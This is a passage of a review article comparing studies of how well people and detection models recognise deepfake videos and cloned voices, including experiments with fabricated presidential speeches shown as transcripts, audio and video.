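The recruits in the second experiment recognised about 75% of the real clips, the same share as the participants of Köbis and colleagues, but they caught 57% of the fakes, compared with 40% in the Köbis study. The 57% seems to include clips that the researchers had distorted, and the figure for undistorted clips alone was 60%. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested 1,901 students in Florida on 70 videos from the same dataset, and their result fell between those of the two studies. The table adds d' and c, calculated from each study's overall rates.

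| Test | Real clips identified | Fakes identified | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | 75% | 40% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Groh and colleagues, recruits | 75% | 57% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Groh and colleagues, recruits, undistorted clips | 75% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Groh and colleagues, visitors, undistorted clips | 78% | 68% | 1.22 | 0.15 |

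So although the 2021 participants and the recruits scored equally on real clips, their sensitivity differed twofold. The choice of videos is the most likely reason. The 2021 clips came from the pool of fakes that had fooled a detection model, while the 50 clips in the second experiment were a random sample that included crude fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues started from a random selection but kept only well-lit clips of one person facing the camera. Other differences may have contributed. Groh's recruits saw five example videos first, the best-performing tenth of recruits earned a bonus, and the analysis left out people who failed an attention check.

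The two studies probably share few or no clips, although both took them from the same contest. Köbis and colleagues used the contest's training videos, and Groh and colleagues' second experiment used its final test set, so those two sets have no clips in common. Only the 56 pairs in the first experiment could include clips that Köbis and colleagues also used. Neither the 2021 paper nor the preprint by Groh and colleagues reports how many clips the studies shared, but the expected number is 0.3 if both teams drew at random from all 3,000 fakes.

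The common pool allows the single-clip and paired results to be compared. A d' of 0.43 on single clips predicts about 62% correct on pairs, but for half of the pairs in the first experiment, more than 83% of viewers were right. Keener participants may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from seeing the genuine version alongside the fake, which helped more than the theory predicts, as it did with synthetic voices in the study by Mai and colleagues.

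Practice does not explain the better results, since accuracy in the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, did not change as they watched more clips. They did become more inclined to answer "fake", by 0.9% with each clip, and by the end were about 18% better at catching fakes and 18% worse at recognising real clips. The model's estimates may have encouraged this, since they often exposed fakes that participants had just accepted as real. In the first experiment, participants who got feedback did not detectably improve over the first ten pairs either, although ten pairs is little training.

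### How detection models do now

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also ran two detection models on their 70 videos. The better one classified 49% correctly, compared with 63% for the students. It caught 83% of the fakes but recognised only 14% of the real clips, so it labelled most clips fake. But with still pictures of faces, a different model classified 97% correctly, compared with 49% for another 2,203 students.

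The researchers deliberately chose video models that had not been trained on the DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset, whereas the picture model was known to work on the type of generator that made the fake faces. The results therefore do not show that people are better with video and machines with photographs. Familiarity with the material made a large difference in the synthetic-voice study by Mai and colleagues. Detectors trained on similar recordings separated real and fake perfectly, while one tested on unfamiliar material did worse than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.25.

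Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. They trained 95 versions of 32 published detector designs and tested them on two sets of 1,000 videos, one based on YouTube footage and the other on phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home. For each set, 100 people judged 60 videos each, so about six people saw each video.

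| Judge | YouTube footage | Phone recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74% | 78% |
| Average detector | 61% | 54% |
| People combined | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

People mostly erred by accepting fakes and detectors by flagging real videos, so combining them removed the most confident mistakes of both. On the phone recordings, though, adding the detectors did not improve accuracy. Such small crowds succeeded here, in contrast to the result of Soprano and colleagues, probably because most individuals were already right about most of these face swaps.

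Judging detectors by their average is harsh, because the average includes designs that nobody would choose now and versions trained on older fakes. But individual detectors also do badly on unfamiliar footage. Postiglione and colleagues describe how a US judge asked them in early 2025 for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and the detection algorithms failed to recognise the results. The camera moved a lot and the face was often small or partly hidden. Fakes that circulate online present similar problems. Soprano and colleagues point to *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes found online in 2024, on which detectors did far worse than on laboratory collections. Commercial detectors did better on that collection than off-the-shelf open-source models, but were still less accurate than forensic analysts.

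## Political speeches as transcript, audio and video: Groh and colleagues, 2024

Viewers in the 2021 and 2022 studies mostly had little more than a stranger's face to judge by. With a well-known politician, the voice and the words could also help viewers recognize a fake. Groh and colleagues therefore presented real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden as transcripts, audio, silent video and video with sound. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,215 people recruited through Prolific.

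Earlier research supported two different predictions. According to the "realism heuristic" from communication research, people trust video more than text because it looks more like the world, so a fabricated speech should be more believable on video than in text. But video also gives viewers more clues that a speech is fake, because its maker has to get the voice, mouth movements and timing right as well as the words. Both predictions could be true at once. In signal detection terms, greater trust in video would raise the cutoff (c), while extra clues would raise sensitivity (d').

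### The speeches

The set contains 32 speeches, half of them fabricated, averaging 21 seconds. For each fake, the researchers wrote a script, recorded a professional voice actor reading it, and used the program Wav2Lip to make a lip-sync deepfake from real footage of the president. For the 2023 experiments, they made better versions by picking footage that suited lip-syncing, touching up the picture with face-swapping software, and adding background noise. They also gave each fake a second soundtrack, made with a text-to-speech model tuned to the president's voice.

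Half of the speeches matched the public's idea of the president's views, and half went against it. This prevents viewers from doing well by calling every surprising statement fake. It also limits how much anyone can learn from the words alone, which affects what we can conclude from the transcript results.

### From transcript to full video

In Experiment 1, 501 Americans judged up to 32 speeches, each in a randomly chosen format. They knew that half were fake and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers also ran an unregistered version on their website with 41,313 visitors, about three quarters of them from outside the United States.

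| Format | Experiment 1, recruits (actors' voices) | Experiment 1, visitors (actors' voices) | Experiment 3 (synthetic voices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65%, with or without subtitles | not used |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65%, with or without subtitles | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

The formats ranked in the same order of accuracy in both versions of Experiment 1. Richer formats helped the recruits recognise both real and fabricated speeches, but helped more with the fabrications. The realism heuristic would predict that richer formats make fabrications harder to recognise.

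The visitors scored 43% on transcripts, whereas people who know nothing about American politics should score about 50% by guessing. A score well below 50%, from so many people, suggests that the visitors did use the words and that the words misled them. Some of the real speeches probably sounded less like the president than the invented ones did.

Experiment 2 tested whether the type of voice in a fake affected detection. The 302 participants watched 20 videos each, without feedback and without knowing how many were fake. They correctly identified 86% of the real presidential videos, 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. For five of the 16 faked speeches, the synthetic-voice version was significantly harder to detect than the actor's version.

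These rates correspond to a d' of about 2.0 for the actors' voices and 1.7 for the synthetic ones. The recruits in the 2022 study had a d' of 0.92 on undistorted clips. Even with synthetic voices, people were much better at judging presidents than strangers' faces, though the two studies also used different types of fakes.

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison of formats with 1,006 people and only synthetic voices. Accuracy on audio alone was 65%, compared with 81% in Experiment 1. The drop probably has other causes besides the voices, because participants in Experiment 3 also got no feedback and did not know the base rate. Listening was now only slightly more useful than watching a silent video with subtitles. Full video was significantly easier to judge than the transcript for 21 of the 32 speeches.

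Participants did better with sound and picture together than one would expect from adding up two separate sources of evidence. For an unbiased judge, 65% on audio corresponds to a d' of 0.77, and 62% on subtitled silent video to a d' of 0.61. If the evidence from each were independent, the combined sensitivity would be

√(0.77² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.98

which gives an accuracy of 69%, compared with the observed 74%. (The true prediction should be a little lower, because both formats contain the same words.) The extra accuracy may come from checking whether the voice fits the lips, which is possible only with both. People do report using this clue. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which compares how deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people judge deepfakes, the most common themes in their explanations were motion (38.1%) and the match between sound and picture (30.9%).

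### When most of the speeches are fake

Experiment 3 also varied the base rate, the share of speeches that were fake. Without telling participants, the researchers made 4 of the 20 speeches fake for one group and 16 of 20 for the other. The preprint describes the base rate's influence on discernment as minimal, while the published article reports no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

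The base rate did affect which mistakes people made. The group that saw mostly fakes was 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes, so people were less inclined to answer "fake" when fakes were common. Groh and colleagues suggest that participants did not expect so many fakes. Participants may instead have tried to use both answers about equally often, and become reluctant to answer "fake" after doing so many times. Either way, they seem to have raised their threshold for answering "fake" while remaining about as good at telling fakes from real speeches. Both base rates were far above the rate in everyday media, so the experiment is weak evidence about viewers who rarely see a fake.

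### Real footage with a false voice

In Experiment 4, the researchers removed visual flaws by using only genuine footage. They had a voice actor re-record the 16 real speeches. The 206 participants heard either the president or the actor, with or without the footage, and judged whose voice it was.

| Format | Actor's voice called an actor's | President's voice called an actor's | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
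| Audio alone | 85% | 24% | 1.7 | −0.17 |
| Audio with real footage | 75% | 16% | 1.7 | 0.17 |

The percentages come from the published regression, and the last two columns come from the formulas given earlier. Accuracy was about 80% in both formats and sensitivity was the same, but the cutoff changed. People were more willing to believe a voice, genuine or not, when it came with real footage.

So the realism heuristic applies when the picture contains no clues. In the other experiments, flaws in the lip-syncing may have outweighed the trust that video adds. If lip-sync programs stop leaving visible flaws, video could lose its advantage over audio and make people more trusting instead.

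Practice made little difference. In Experiment 1, where participants got feedback, accuracy rose by 0.12 points with each speech, or about 4 points over the whole set. The researchers found no improvement in Experiments 2 and 3, which gave no feedback. But in Experiment 4, accuracy rose by 0.3 points per item without feedback, so it isn't clear that feedback caused the gain in Experiment 1. Brief training may be no more effective for synthetic voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed listeners' brain responses but did not help them tell synthetic voices from real ones.

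### Suspicion without a prompt

All of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In Experiment 5, 200 people saw, heard or read ten of the presidential speeches and just wrote down what came to mind. Three of the researchers then decided by majority vote which answers expressed a suspicion of fabrication.

| Format | Fabricated speeches suspected | Real speeches suspected |
|---|---|---|
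| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio (synthetic voice) | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

People were again most likely to notice a fake when they saw it on video, but they expressed no suspicion of about two thirds of the fake videos. These figures correspond to a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.0. People were less sensitive than in Experiment 2 and, mainly, needed much stronger evidence before they mentioned a problem. Some may also have had doubts they did not write down. Each participant saw one crude deepfake in which a man's face and glasses visibly change, and 13.5% of the answers about it expressed no suspicion.

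The researchers showed this crude fake to some people at the start and to others at the end. Those who saw it at the start were 7.4 points more suspicious of fabricated speeches (just short of statistical significance) and 6.3 points more suspicious of real ones. Seeing it first seems to have made people warier, but not noticeably better at telling the two apart.

Even 6% of real videos is a lot when fakes are rare. Suppose that people respond in the same way to 10,000 videos of which 1% are fake:

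- Fakes suspected: 100 × 0.324 ≈ 32
- Real videos suspected: 9,900 × 0.06 = 594
- Share of suspicions that are right: 32/(32 + 594) ≈ 5%

If half the videos were fake, about 84% of the suspicions would be right. If only 1% were fake, a viewer's suspicion would raise the chance that a video is fake from 1% to 5%, which justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to dismiss the video.

Having to spend 30 seconds on each item and write a comment probably made participants more attentive than people scrolling through a feed. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, found much lower accuracy among people who were not looking for fakes. They told 2,016 Americans that the study was about communication styles and showed each of them two short clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Afterwards, they explained deepfakes and asked whether the person in each clip was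 real. Accuracy was 51%. Based on the published counts, participants labeled about 28% of the fakes and about 27% of the real clips as fake, so they barely distinguished between the two.

Lovato and colleagues compare this with the 66% figure for recruits in the 2022 study, who knew they were looking for deepfakes. The 15-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of a warning, because the two studies used different clips and participants, and Lovato and colleagues' participants answered from memory. Those participants also had to say whether the person was real or "fictionally created", a confusing description of a face swap on a real actor.

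### How something is said, and what is said

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. Their results clearly show that voice and picture were more useful than the words, but not that people relied on them more. The researchers had balanced the speeches so that a president's known views were little help in telling real from fake, so a reader who relied entirely on those views would score close to chance. The visitors' 43% suggests that many readers did rely on the content. With a less balanced set of speeches, the words could be a much better clue, as they may have been for the fake Putin and Kim clips in the 2022 study.

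An earlier study, Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found a fabricated scandal about as credible in video as in audio or text. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU, describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. In one, participants scrolled through a news feed that might contain an invented scandal about the presidential candidate Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw the video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text.

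Differences in design could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Barari and colleagues used one scandal about one politician, and if people mainly asked themselves whether Warren would do such a thing, the format would hardly matter. Groh and colleagues averaged over many speeches, half of them real, and mostly asked people directly about fabrication. Groh and colleagues also suggest that viewers of the videos in the earlier study may have noticed distortions or signs of satire, which could have offset any extra trust in video.

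Content seems to have mattered more in the second 2020 experiment. Participants looked for deepfakes among eight news videos, and the share who recognised a fake ranged from 21% for Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about a tax plan to 89% for Trump announcing his resignation. The fakes also differed in quality, so the words can't explain the whole range. But party loyalty affected judgements of genuine footage, where there was no manipulation to notice. A real recording of Barack Obama speaking to the Russian president near an open microphone was accepted as real by 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats, according to WashU. The same recording was the hardest real video to identify in Experiment 2 of the 2024 study. Groh and colleagues had planned to examine party loyalty in Experiment 1, but left the analysis out because they decided it would not directly test for motivated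 reasoning.

The choice of speakers and footage also limits how far the results generalize. Most Americans have heard Trump and Biden many times, and the forward-facing footage suited the lip-sync program. Viewers would be less familiar with how a little-known candidate looks and sounds, but footage of that candidate in a crowd would be harder to fake well with these tools.

### Newer voices

Mai and colleagues found 70% accuracy for single clips. This did not depend on familiarity with the speaker or on content, because in each language they used one unknown woman's voice reading neutral sentences.

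Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone 220 ordinary Americans. Listeners recognised 67.4% of the real recordings and 60.8% of the clones, an average of 64%. That is almost the same as the 65% for the synthetic presidents in Experiment 3. Barrington and colleagues consider political speeches unusual because listeners know the speakers and their cadences, but the similar scores suggest that this knowledge may not help much once the imitation is good. (The comparison is rough, since the voices came from different tools.)

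A separate group of listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two different people with similar voices. Synthetic speech was easier to recognise in longer and unscripted recordings, so short political statements read from a script may be harder to detect. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners leaned towards calling clones human.

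In January 2024, a robocall in Biden's cloned voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The cloned voice came from the same service that Barrington and colleagues tested, and listeners could not check it against the speaker's lip movements.

### Newer video

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage in combining sound and picture, but overall accuracy was much lower than in Groh and colleagues' study. They asked 1,276 people to judge media in a format resembling a news feed. The version published in October 2025 gives accuracies of 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Thirty clips appeared both with and without sound, and accuracy on them was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without. This is the best evidence that the benefit of sound is not limited to videos of presidents,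 although it is small, at about five points. The first preprint dates from March 2024, so the study does not show how well people detect fakes from the generators of 2025 and 2026.

The closest test for those is Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*. They made five-second clips of people speaking in public with seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, and showed them without sound. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. These rates imply a d' of about 0.77, so viewers could still partly tell fake from real, although the paper's title claims that people no longer can. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, their accuracy would be 64%, the same as for silent presidential videos in Experiment 1.

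The speakers and viewers were different, so fakes may have become harder to spot since 2021 despite that match. Within their own study, Shykula and colleagues found people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, with similar accuracy on real clips, so the fully generated scenes were considerably more convincing.

DF26 does not test political speeches like those in the 2024 study. It has no sound, and because of platform restrictions, its fake official statements come only from open-source models, not the commercial generators. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) includes politicians but uses older clips, such as Jeremy Corbyn endorsing Boris Johnson and Obama warning about fake news. Neither study tests whether viewers can still hear and see that something is wrong when a current generator produces both the voice and the face of a politician they know.
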